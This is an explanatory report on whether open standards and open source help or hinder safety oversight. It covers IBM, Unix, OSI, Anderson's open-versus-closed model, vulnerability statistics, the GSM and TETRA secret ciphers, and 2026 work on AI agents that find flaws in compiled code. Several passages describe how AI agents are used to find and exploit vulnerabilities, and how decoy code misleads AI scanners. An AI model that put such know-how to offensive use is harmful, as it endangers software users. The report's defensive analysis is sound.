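# Did Open Interoperability Standards Help or Hinder Safety Oversight?

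## What open standards are and what oversight requires

An open standard is a published specification of an interface that anyone may read and build to. An interface is the agreed way two systems or parts exchange signals, data or commands, such as the wiring of a plug, the layout of a message between two computers, or the list of requests a program may make of an operating system. Products from different makers should work together if they follow the same specification, a property called interoperability. In a proprietary system, one maker controls the interfaces and decides who may connect or see how the system works.

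In the early 1960s most computers and telephone networks were proprietary. Over the next four decades published interfaces spread through computing, telephony and networking, largely because buyers wanted a choice of supplier and smaller companies wanted to enter the market. Safety was rarely the motive, but the change affected how easily outsiders could examine a system, how quickly makers could correct its faults, and who was held responsible when it did harm. People still disagree about whether the effect was good on balance, and designers of AI agent protocols and downloadable AI models now face the same question.

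### Three meanings of "open"

Governments and standards bodies disagree on what makes a standard open. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, has called "open standard" "a feel-good term with no actual technical meaning". Mark Nottingham, who chairs the group responsible for the web's HTTP protocol, thinks that goes too far. His *Openness in Internet standards necessary but insufficient* (APNIC, 2024) sorts the official definitions by whether they focus on the process of making a standard or on the result. US officials (in OMB Circular A-119) and the European Union (in Regulation 1025/2012) focus on the process, and expect interested parties to have access to it. The British government's Open Standards Principles focus on the result, which users must be able to copy, distribute and use freely or at low cost.

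The 2005 *Definition of "Open Standards"* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, requires a publicly available text and a consensus process reasonably open to all interested parties. The publisher may still charge a reasonable price for the text, and patent holders may charge for licences.

None of these definitions requires anyone to publish source code, the human-readable text of a program. People often confuse open standards with open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. A published interface, published source code, and a standard-setting process that outsiders can join are distinct, and each has existed entirely or almost entirely without the other two.

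IBM published interfaces for its System/360 computers, launched in 1964. The specifications were clear and readily available, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*, and other companies used them to build disk and tape drives that customers could plug in instead of IBM's own. IBM did not have to reveal the inner design of its drives, and it gave outsiders no vote on the next version of the interface.

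Unix, an operating system that Bell Laboratories began in 1969, had the reverse arrangement. Universities, research institutes and companies received the source code in the 1970s, and each changed it in its own way. The Open Group, the consortium that now holds the Unix trademark, recalls in *History and Timeline* that the resulting systems could seldom work together without a significant investment of time and effort. Recipients could read the code, but they had no agreed interface. (AT&T, the owner of Bell Laboratories, kept ownership of Unix, so this was not open-source software in the modern sense.)

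Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a project to standardise computer networking that began in the late 1970s, had an open process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which ran it, gave any interested party the right to take part in the design. The finished text was harder to get, because equipment makers had to buy paper copies from ISO one at a time, as the historian Andrew Russell explains in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Still, anyone with the money could read an OSI standard, so the separation between an open process and open access to the text is not perfect. OSI would probably count as open under the ITU's definition, while under the British one the answer would depend on the price.

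High fees for a standard's text affect safety as well as competition because, as Nottingham notes in the APNIC article, they deter independent reviewers as well as would-be makers. A right to join the process may help outside reviewers less than it appears to. Nottingham describes standards work as requiring great technical expertise, significant time and frequent international travel, with a small group of specialists often acting as gatekeepers for each subject. A researcher without an industry sponsor is unlikely to last long in that process, but can read a free specification. For questions of safety, then, the most useful definition of an open standard is a published text that anyone may read and build to. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, fall outside all of these categories.

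### The parts of oversight

Oversight of a system's safety consists of inspection, patching and accountability. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Inspection is the examination of a system by people independent of its maker. When a system has one maker, outsiders see what that maker chooses to show them. They can still test the product, but without a specification they may struggle to tell a fault from intended behaviour. When many makers build to one published interface, a researcher can read the rules, run the same test on every product and report which products break the rules. But the published part may be small. A specification of how two machines exchange messages reveals little about what either machine does with a message it receives, and the makers may keep the code for that secret.

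Patching means writing a fix for a flaw and getting it installed on the machines in use. The most concerning flaws are vulnerabilities, which let someone break a system's security. A common measure of patching is the exposure window, the time between when a vulnerability becomes known and when its fix is installed. A sole maker writes one fix and often knows who its customers are, but if it is slow or has gone out of business, usually nobody else can do the job. Where there are many makers, a mistake in one company's product may not affect its competitors' products, and customers can sometimes switch. A mistake in the standard itself is worse, because every maker that followed the standard has copied the mistake and must issue its own fix.

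Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a failure, repair it or pay for it. A customer who buys the whole system from one company knows whom to call, though the contract may limit what that company owes. When several companies supply the parts, failures often appear where two products connect, and each company can blame the other. A published specification can help because it lets a third party determine which product departed from it.

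In the early 1990s, X/Open, a consortium of Unix suppliers, offered a brand that vendors could put on their products. According to *History and Timeline*, vendors guaranteed that branded products met X/Open's specifications, and testing supported the guarantee. Buyers had spent over $7 billion on branded systems by 1993. The guarantee covered interfaces rather than safety, so a product could conform fully and still contain vulnerabilities.

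### How the main systems opened

IBM announced the System/360 on 7 April 1964 as a single family of computers that could all run the same programs. Before that, according to IBM, anyone buying a new computer had to scrap their existing programs. Other companies first built equipment to attach to the System/360 and later copied the central computer. The best-known copy came from Gene Amdahl, the System/360's chief architect. According to the Computer History Museum's *Amdahl 470V/6 Computer*, his company introduced the machine in 1975, and it ran the same software as IBM's then-current models and cost less.

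Rivals still depended on IBM for information about the interfaces. In 1984 IBM settled a four-year antitrust case with the European Community by agreeing to release the data that competing equipment needed, generally within four months, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Demand seems to have been slight at first. IBM's Paris office said that nobody had yet asked for further details of its new Sierra machines, and the responsible European official doubted that the undertaking was very useful at that stage (Dow Jones, *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM*, 1985). The potential readers were competitors rather than safety reviewers, but in either case a right to see an interface does not ensure that anyone looks at it.

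**Unix, X/Open and POSIX.** Unix vendors formed X/Open in 1984 to agree on common interfaces. The standard was open, but the process was fairly closed because existing members voted on whether to admit new ones. The European Commission's *Decisions Art. 81/82 (ex 85/86)* lists the group's conditional exemption from competition rules in December 1986. In 1988 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published POSIX.1, which The Open Group's *The Enviable Pedigree of UNIX® and POSIX®* (2016) describes as the first attempt outside AT&T and the University of California at Berkeley to create common programming interfaces for Unix. X/Open's own guide covered the same interfaces and added others. Two rival camps of vendors kept disputing whose version of the code should prevail. The dispute mattered much less for the Unix name after 1994, when X/Open, which by then owned the trademark, separated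 it from any particular code. Since then a system has earned the name by meeting a published specification.

**OSI and TCP/IP.** In 1977, British computer makers proposed what became OSI, partly to open a market that IBM and the telephone monopolies dominated. Governments backed it, and the US Department of Commerce required federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. The competing design was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet runs. A small community of contractors to ARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, developed it. Makers could implement it for free, and ARPA and another defence agency paid for versions in popular operating systems, including Berkeley's Unix. By the mid-1990s, TCP/IP had prevailed over OSI.

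Historians and policy writers explain the result differently. Russell, in IEEE Spectrum, blames OSI's openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose representatives exploited the other delegates' quarrels. When computer engineers and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design, the committees put both into the standard. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, instead describe OSI as formal and top-down, and attribute TCP/IP's success to its preference for "rough consensus and running code". Both accounts fit a slow process with elaborate rules, but Russell's is more detailed and draws on interviews with participants. On either account, the network that prevailed began with a freely available text and a small group of designers.

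About 20 years after the System/360, other companies began to copy IBM's first personal computer. IBM says it chose to allow these clones, and credits that decision with launching the PC industry. The consequence for oversight was that the owner of a faulty PC might have to deal with one company for the machine, another for the operating system and several more for the parts inside.

Web standards are free to read, but the bodies that publish them generally keep control over changes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) requires authors to hand over copyright and by default does not permit modified versions. In the APNIC article, Nottingham notes a famous exception in which W3C released some documents under a more permissive licence, which allowed control of HTML, the language of web pages, to pass to another group, the WHATWG. Being able to change a standard without its publisher's consent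 could matter for safety if the publisher neglects a flaw.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing the closed computers of the 1960s with the open networks of the 1990s cannot isolate the effect of open standards, because too much else changed at the same time.

The most obvious change was the number of machines. Lottor, in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted 213 computers connected to the internet in August 1981, 28,174 in December 1987 and 727,000 in January 1992. Subscribers to the mailing list Commercialization & Privatization of the Internet (1992) were discussing these figures in February 1992. Unix installations grew from 45,000 in 1983 to 1.2 million in 1989, the period in which X/Open and POSIX appeared.

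Growth on this scale can distort comparisons of incident counts over time. The internet had about 3,400 times as many computers in January 1992 as in August 1981. If open standards had made each computer ten times less likely to suffer a break-in during a given year, the annual number of break-ins would still have risen about 340-fold, and a count of incidents alone would have made open standards look harmful.

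Computers also became more connected. A computer alone in a locked room is hard to attack whatever its maker has published about it, while strangers can reach a computer on the internet. The managers of the internet's government-subsidised backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992, one year after the release of the web, so the web's open standards and the arrival of businesses on the network are almost impossible to separate by date. The same difficulty arises with industrial control systems, many of which adopted common technology and outside connections together.

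The distortion does not always count against openness. A larger network attracts more attackers, but it also attracts more researchers looking for flaws and lets makers deliver fixes faster than by mailing tapes or disks. Records are also uneven. No public register of vulnerabilities covered the mainframes of the 1960s, so a lack of known flaws in them is weak evidence that they were safe.

Some of the growth was itself a result of openness, a complication that better data would not remove. Russell quotes an engineer at IBM France who contrasted TCP/IP, which was free and ready to load, with OSI, which was more complete but expensive. If free standards helped to put millions of computers within reach of attackers, then some of the resulting harm should be counted as an effect of open standards. Someone choosing between an open and a closed design for a fixed number of machines should leave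 the growth out, but a government deciding whether to promote an open standard across an industry should probably count it.

One way to avoid the worst of these problems is to compare similar products, one open and one closed, that were on sale in the same years and faced much the same attackers. The main weakness is that the maker of a closed product may fix a flaw without telling anyone, which makes its record look better than it is. The products may also differ in popularity, and attackers tend to prefer widely used targets.

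Another approach is to compare a single standard before and after a specific change, such as a corrected error in its text or a new testing requirement. The makers and users stay largely the same, and the network around them has less time to grow if the interval is short.

The clearest evidence on patching comes from cases where the same fix reaches devices through different supply chains. The date the fix became available is usually known, so delays can be compared. If one group of devices gets the fix within days and another waits months, likely causes include the number of companies between the fix's developer and the device's owner, and how well each company does its part.

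## Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Anyone who can see how a system works can look for its flaws, whether to report them or to exploit them. Supporters of open-source software have long argued that this helps defenders more. Eric Raymond summarized their argument in his 1998 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In a 2002 paper, the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution argued the opposite, that publishing code lets would-be attackers study it for weaknesses. Both arguments and most of the measurements are about source code, but the reasoning applies to anything that makes flaws easier to find, including a published interface.

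### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, concluded that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He first made the argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). He used "open" and "closed" to mean only that flaws are easier or harder to find and fix.

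Testers first find the flaws that show up most often, perhaps one that causes a failure every ten minutes, and then rarer ones. Each repair makes the system more reliable, but the remaining flaws take longer to find. In the mid-1980s E. N. Adams found from the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

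Suppose a flaw causes ε failures per hour on average. The chance that testers have not found it after t hours is e^(−εt), so its expected contribution to the system's failure rate is ε × e^(−εt). That product is small for a common flaw, because testers have almost certainly found it, and small for a very rare one, because it rarely causes a failure. Flaws with a rate of about 1/t contribute most. In Anderson's model, a large, heavily tested system has about the same number of flaws in each tenfold band of rarity. The contributions add up to roughly K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. For security, a failure means that someone finds a way past the system's protections.

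If closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, testers accomplish in t hours only what they could do in t/λ hours with the source. They leave more flaws behind, and an attacker who had the source would succeed at a rate of λK/t. But the attackers lack the source too, so they are λ times slower and the rate returns to K/t.

With K = 100 and 10,000 hours of testing, an open system fails at a rate of 100/10,000, or 0.01 per hour of attack. If λ is 5 and nobody outside has the source, the same testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with it, which would raise the rate to 0.05. But attackers are also slowed by a factor of 5, which brings the rate back to 0.01. The rate changes only when one side has the source and the other does not.

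| Testers | Attackers | Useful hours of testing | Failures per hour of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the source | Have the source | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Lack it | Lack it | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Have the source | Lack it | 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Lack it | Have the source | 2,000 | 0.05 |

The third row shows the outcome a proprietary company hopes for. Its own staff test with the source code, attackers work without it, and the failure rate falls to a fifth. The fourth row could describe a company that relies on outside testers and then has its source code stolen.

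Anderson expected the advantage in the third row to fade, because a commercial product's customers soon do far more testing than its staff. Suppose 50 employees each test for 1,000 hours with the source, and 20,000 customers then each use the product for 500 hours without it. At λ = 5, the customers' 10 million hours are equivalent to 2 million hours with the source, compared with the employees' 50,000. Attackers then succeed only about 2% less often than they would if everyone had the source. Anderson put λ between 3 and 5 for mature systems, following an estimate by the software researchers Fenton and Neil.

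The equivalence depends on several assumptions. There must be enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, and the flaws must be independent and identically distributed. Testers and attackers must find them at random, and makers must fix each flaw as soon as anyone finds it, without introducing new ones. Anderson compared his result to a theorem in economics that different types of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different sums under slightly different rules, and the theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions whose absence could explain the differences.

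### Where the symmetry breaks

The K/t formula describes a system that has had time to settle, so it doesn't account for delays in fixing bugs. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, an attacker can quickly search Linux's public code for places where it works, while doing the same for Windows requires building and running tests. The open system is at a disadvantage until its maintainers have fixed the problem and users have installed the fix. Repairs can be slow in closed systems too. Adams reported that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson thought delay might be the dominant factor in network security when he was writing, because most attacks used published vulnerabilities that already had patches.

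Security flaws are sometimes correlated, so finding one leads to many others. Banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Correlation can also help defenders, as when a new compiler blocks a whole class of memory errors.

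**Vendor incentives.** Anderson's team found that makers of security products preferred to keep quiet about flaws and often shipped patches only when something like television coverage forced them to. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Silence is probably easier when outsiders cannot read the code, so this incentive tends to count against closed systems. However, Anderson noted that paid maintainers may be easier to coordinate than volunteers once the excitement of a new project wears off.

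Testing is boring, and volunteers generally fix the failures that irritate them. Anderson doubted that they would give Linux's smartcard drivers as much attention as a hostile government might. A component's safety depends on the scrutiny it gets, which is a serious problem for Raymond's slogan that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." But if flaws are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one area.

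Anderson considered the large number of rare flaws in a system the more important advantage for attackers. If a system has a million flaws that each surface once in a billion hours, together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find only about 1,000 of the million flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand.

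Anderson did not use this example to compare open and closed code, but its numbers can be used that way. If closing the code slows everyone fivefold, the defender finds 200 of the million flaws instead of 1,000, which makes little difference, but the attacker needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. So λ cancels only if testing removes a large share of the flaws that attackers are likely to find. Otherwise, closing the code helps the defender.

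Even then the benefit may not last. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder before others learn where it is. Attackers on widely sold software can try repeatedly and share what they learn, so λ should fall as discoveries accumulate. Swire made an exception for surveillance, since an intruder can attack without noticing a hidden camera.

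### Measurements on real software

Researchers have tried to measure whether testing reduces the number of vulnerabilities left in software. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), followed OpenBSD, a security-focused open-source operating system, through fifteen versions over 7.5 years. Of the vulnerabilities reported, 62% were already present in the first version they studied. They found strong statistical evidence of a decrease, but it was slow. The vulnerabilities present at the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Guido Schryen, in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), wrote that this seems to refute Raymond's claim. It counts against a strong version of the claim, that public code quickly loses its flaws, but is compatible with a weaker one, that review works slowly.

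Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became less vulnerable over time, but today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. This suggests that much of the improvement came from repairs to old code. It also fits Anderson's expectation that most failures in a mature system come from newly added code, because testers have had less time to examine it.

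Neither study compared open software with closed, but Schryen compared eight open packages with nine closed ones, all widely used. He chose products with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, or the Apache web server and Microsoft's IIS. He took vulnerabilities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database as of January 2009 and checked by hand whether the vendor had issued a patch for each.

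The median share of published vulnerabilities left without a patch was 17.6% for the open packages and 30.4% for the closed ones. The share varied more among the closed packages, with a standard deviation of 24.7 percentage points against 6.9 for the open ones. Microsoft had both extremes, with 4% unpatched in Office 2003 and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Apple's Mac OS X, at about 7%, did better than most of the open packages. Schryen concluded that patching depended mainly on the vendor's policy, although open development seemed to prevent extremely bad behaviour.

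He also compared severity. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.7 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones, and the share of highly severe vulnerabilities was about 30% for open packages and 46% for closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.11 for the scores and p = 0.06 for the shares), but with only 17 packages, a real difference would have to be large to be significant. The results are therefore weak evidence that open and closed software are equally safe, and they somewhat favour open software.

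The study is also limited to published vulnerabilities, so it misses any that closed vendors fixed silently. Schryen had no reliable disclosure dates, so he could not measure how long patches took to appear. He also could not adjust for each program's size or market share.

His data are also relevant to depletion. Anderson's formula implies that each doubling of total testing time turns up the same number of flaws, so disclosures should become less frequent if testing continues at a steady pace. But for 12 of the 17 packages, disclosed vulnerabilities accumulated at a roughly constant rate. Either the supply of flaws was barely shrinking or more people were looking each year, and it is hard to tell which without a measure of effort. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), which used up to a decade of data on popular open and closed products, supports the idea that attention matters. In its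 analysis of the time from release to the fourth disclosed vulnerability, factors outside the software mattered much more than the software's own properties.

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead, in a 2010 paper that, according to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, used 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of a security company over two years. Attackers tried to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software about three days sooner than those in proprietary software, and the attempts spread roughly 50% more widely. In a later summary, *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham explained that public code may let reviewers find vulnerabilities before release but may help attackers exploit those found afterwards. This is the effect of delay that Anderson described.

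On the Dailydave security mailing list, a poster signing as dave (2010) disputed the comparison, arguing that a single widely attacked vulnerability in WordPress, the open-source publishing system, could skew the whole result, and that Microsoft's practice of releasing fixes in bundles distorted the figures for closed software. Ransbotham's study also starts from known vulnerabilities, so any that reviewers removed before release do not count in open software's favour. The result is good evidence that a known vulnerability is more dangerous in open code, but it does not show that open code is more dangerous overall.

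### AI search and the Cal.com dispute

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code after five years as an open-source project. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that exploiting an application used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, whereas AI can now scan a public codebase systematically. He compared open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company released a separate version, Cal.diy, under a permissive licence and said it hoped to return to open source one day.

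Sourav Rudra (2026), in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, replied that defenders can use the same AI tools, as the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman appeared to be doing. Rudra wondered whether AI was a scapegoat, and pointed out that Cal.com had already rewritten core parts of its commercial product, including authentication, so customers were no longer using the public code. This weakens the company's reason for closing that code, because attackers reading it were not seeing the actual product, but it also means that outside reviewers were not checking the actual product.

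In Anderson's terms, Cal.com was aiming for the third row of the table, where its own testers have the source and attackers do not. Whether it gets there depends on how much testing it loses. In the worst case, outsiders would stop looking for flaws on its behalf altogether. With λ = 5, the company would still come out ahead if its own testing amounted to more than a fifth of the total the open product would have received. With λ = 1.5, it would need more than two-thirds. A company that can run AI scanners on its own code all day might manage a fifth, but two-thirds is much harder.

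So a lot depends on λ, and AI is probably reducing it for software that customers install. Proprietary programs usually reach customers as compiled machine instructions, without the names and comments that make source code readable. Recovering the logic by hand is slow and needs expertise. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could rebuild plausible source code from compiled programs, and that its researchers had used this ability to find vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

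Results on Windows support the same conclusion. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an AI agent to examine Windows components without their source code. On a test set, it found all 64 vulnerable functions, while the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35. Two general-purpose coding agents found 61 and 49 without special preparation. The researchers also reported 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities to Microsoft. This is inspection in the sense this report uses, and it did not require Microsoft to publish any code.

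Estimating λ is harder. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) gave three AI agents compiled programs with known vulnerabilities and no source code. The agents triggered the vulnerability in 88%, 85% and 64% of 100 tasks, at an average cost of $15 to $38 a task, but turned it into a working attack in only 20%, 6% and 0%. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites an agent that reproduced 84.5% of known vulnerabilities on a different benchmark, where it had the source code.

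Those similar percentages don't show that λ has fallen to 1. The models and tasks differ, and the percentages are success rates, while λ is a ratio of effort. The agents in the CyberBinGym test also had the corrected version of each program to compare with the vulnerable one. When Wijayadi and colleagues withheld the corrected version from the strongest agent on 20 tasks, its success rate at triggering the vulnerability fell from 90% to 55%. An attacker looking for an unknown vulnerability also lacks a corrected version, since no fix exists yet.

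Program size is another obstacle. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that strong agents tend to load as much of a program's reconstructed code as possible. That code was too large even for models that can take in a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once for 39.1% of Windows applications, compared with 1.9% of programs that come with Linux systems. λ is therefore likely to stay higher for large applications than for small utilities.

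Cal.com's commercial product runs on the company's own servers, so an outsider has no compiled copy to analyse and can only send requests and study the replies. AI may speed up that probing too, but advances in analysing compiled programs are little help here. Closing the source should therefore protect a hosted service more than it protects a program on a customer's computer.

Maintainers may also be able to slow attackers without closing the code. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that an AI agent spends about 11 times as much effort checking a suspected vulnerability as forming the suspicion. They inserted decoys, which looked vulnerable but could never cause damage, into public code. Five AI models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities for the same budget, and an agent that knew about the decoys still found 37.2% fewer.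 In effect, only the maintainers get λ, because they know which code is fake. Independent reviewers do not, so unless the maintainers share the list with them, the decoys slow outside inspection as much as they slow attack.

Pumfleet discussed Cal.com's decision with Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, who published the transcript as *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*. Pennarun was optimistic about depletion. He said that most code has never had a security review and that AI can now examine every change, so software whose makers take security seriously should become hard to attack. Pumfleet answered that he had no access to Mythos and so could not defend against what it might find. His worry is reasonable, because defenders would be at a disadvantage if attackers got stronger tools than they could use.

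Their disagreement depends partly on whether two searchers find the same flaws. If they rarely do, a maker's scans remove few of the vulnerabilities an attacker would find, as in Anderson's example of a million rare flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate from before the AI tools that others rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. Pumfleet complained that each AI scanning service found different vulnerabilities, which suggests that overlap may still be low. Overlap should be higher when attackers and defenders use the same few models, which would give whoever scans first a large advantage.

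In public records for 2026, Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled. Severe vulnerabilities that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were found several times more often than before, so human reviewers had evidently missed a great deal. The time from report to fix and the time from disclosure to attack had not yet changed noticeably.

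AI has put the most strain on Anderson's assumption that makers fix flaws as soon as anyone finds them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that finding vulnerabilities has become cheaper for defenders but checking reports and shipping repairs has not, so a backlog is growing. Mozilla, which has paid staff and its own testing systems, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Volunteer projects cannot expand their repair work in the same way, and Pesoli and colleagues think the problem is worst in open source. Attackers still get the full benefit of easier searching when such a project's code is public, while its users benefit only from the repairs that maintainers have time to make.

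## How published designs are examined by outsiders

Anderson's reliability model, described in the previous section, treats the search for flaws as random testing, which is a fair description of hunting for bugs in a large program but not of how people examine a published design. A specification is much shorter than the software that implements it, and a reader can reason about it before anyone has built a product. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, where designers make claims precise enough for outsiders to test.

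The examination usually takes four steps. A standards body publishes the specification. Outsiders turn the text into a model, a simplified description of the messages, the secrets each party holds and the attacker's powers. They use the model to find an attack or to prove that none exists within it. The standards body then revises the text, and makers change their products.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a short exchange of messages that let two computers confirm each other's identity. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could impersonate another. The flaw had gone unnoticed in the published design for 17 years, partly because the designers had assumed that participants were honest. Lowe fixed it by adding a name to one message, then used a computer tool to search a model of the corrected version for further attacks.

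Researchers now model protocols in two main ways. A symbolic model assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the right key, which makes the protocol simple enough for a computer to search through the possible orders of messages. A computational model is closer to real cryptography because it represents keys as strings of bits. A proof in this model shows that breaking the protocol would be about as hard as solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Both kinds of proof apply only to what the researchers included in the model.

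### Secret ciphers inside public standards

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, set out requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. This is because an operator can replace a stolen key quickly, but a design built into millions of devices is likely to leak eventually and takes years to replace.

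The principle does not require designers to publish. A designer can make a cipher strong enough to survive disclosure and still keep it secret, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) does with some of the ciphers that protect classified information. But the NSA has a large staff to look for weaknesses. A standards body without such a staff needs to publish its designs so that outsiders can check them.

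GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that went into service in the early 1990s, had mostly public specifications, but its developers disclosed the encryption algorithms only under non-disclosure agreements. The original cipher, A5/1, was subject to export restrictions, so they created a weaker one, A5/2, for markets outside Europe. Around 2000, according to Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2001), about 130 million customers relied on A5/1 and another 100 million on A5/2.

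The secrecy lasted less than a decade. A rough outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the exact designs of A5/1 and A5/2 from an ordinary phone. Other researchers broke A5/2 almost at once. Biryukov and colleagues showed that a single PC could recover an A5/1 conversation key in real time if the attacker knew a little of the cipher's output. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) describes an attack on A5/2, first presented in 2003, that needs no known output and finds the key in under a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call.

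Barkan and colleagues also found a flaw outside the ciphers. GSM phones used the same key whichever cipher the network selected, so a phone that still supported A5/2 put its owner's calls at risk even on a network with stronger encryption. Removing A5/2 from handsets was therefore urgent, but the industry took about three years to agree to this, in 2006. Osmocom, which develops open-source mobile network software, records that operators were still using the cipher in the middle of that year.

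A5/1 has lasted much longer. Its successor A5/3, whose design the industry published, arrived in 2002. But in its *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022), the mobile operators' association GSMA still advised networks to keep A5/1 available for old devices, while rating its security as low. For *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025), Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues recorded more than 565,000 messages in which base stations around Bonn told phones which cipher to use. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53.8% of the messages at one of Germany's three largest operators selected A5/1, compared with 16.1% and about 3% at the other two. Old devices might account for some of the difference, but the researchers could not test that by listening alone. Either way, A5/1 was in regular use about 25 years after the first practical attack.

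The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the TETRA radio standard in 1995. Police forces and emergency services in more than 100 countries use it, as do some railways, pipelines and power companies. A slide in Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) calls the arrangement "Public standard, secret crypto". Anyone could read the radio protocol, but only manufacturers and others who signed a strict agreement could see the ciphers.

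Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, began studying the TETRA radio standard in January 2021 and extracted its ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, was for commercial users, including operators of critical infrastructure. ETSI described it as having an 80-bit key, but a step inside the cipher reduced the key to 32 bits. An attacker therefore had to try at most about 4.3 billion keys instead of about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and ordinary consumer hardware could do that in minutes. The attacker could then eavesdrop and, on networks that carried control signals, send false commands to equipment such as circuit breakers. The weakness had existed for 28 years when the company announced it on 24 July 2023.

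Some people had known all along that TEA1's effective key was shorter than 80 bits. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, told the journalist Zetter that TEA1 would not have been exportable with 80 effective bits, and an ETSI spokeswoman added that the vendors knew of the reduction. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable that described the encryption in some TETRA equipment as "less than 40-bits". Customers were the least likely to know, though they needed the information to decide whether to add their own protection.

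ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor", saying that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been sufficient 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue answered by running its attack on a consumer laptop from 1998. The export explanation is credible, and Crypto Museum reports that one of the cipher's developers gave the same account, but export rules do not explain why ETSI advertised an 80-bit key. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (Alich, Askeland and colleagues) notes that a key openly described as 32-bit would have satisfied the same rules.

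Export policy also makes it harder to judge how much harm secrecy did. The designers of A5/2 and TEA1 made them weak deliberately, so publishing the algorithms would not have strengthened them, but it would have shown buyers in 1995 what they were getting. The harm therefore depends on how many of those buyers would have paid for something better, which nobody can now measure.

Murgatroyd's stronger objection was that, apart from the TEA1 weakness, the researchers' findings concerned the protocol, which had always been public. He was partly right. Two of the five vulnerabilities came from the way TETRA radios used the time broadcast by the network and from the lack of any check that encrypted messages were genuine, and both affected networks whichever cipher they used. Two others were in the authentication and identity-hiding cryptography, which was also secret. Outsiders could have found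 the protocol flaws at any time after 1995, yet nobody published them. Midnight Blue attributes the absence of in-depth public research to the secrecy of the ciphers. That seems plausible, since a researcher who cannot examine the ciphers has less reason to spend months on the rest of the system.

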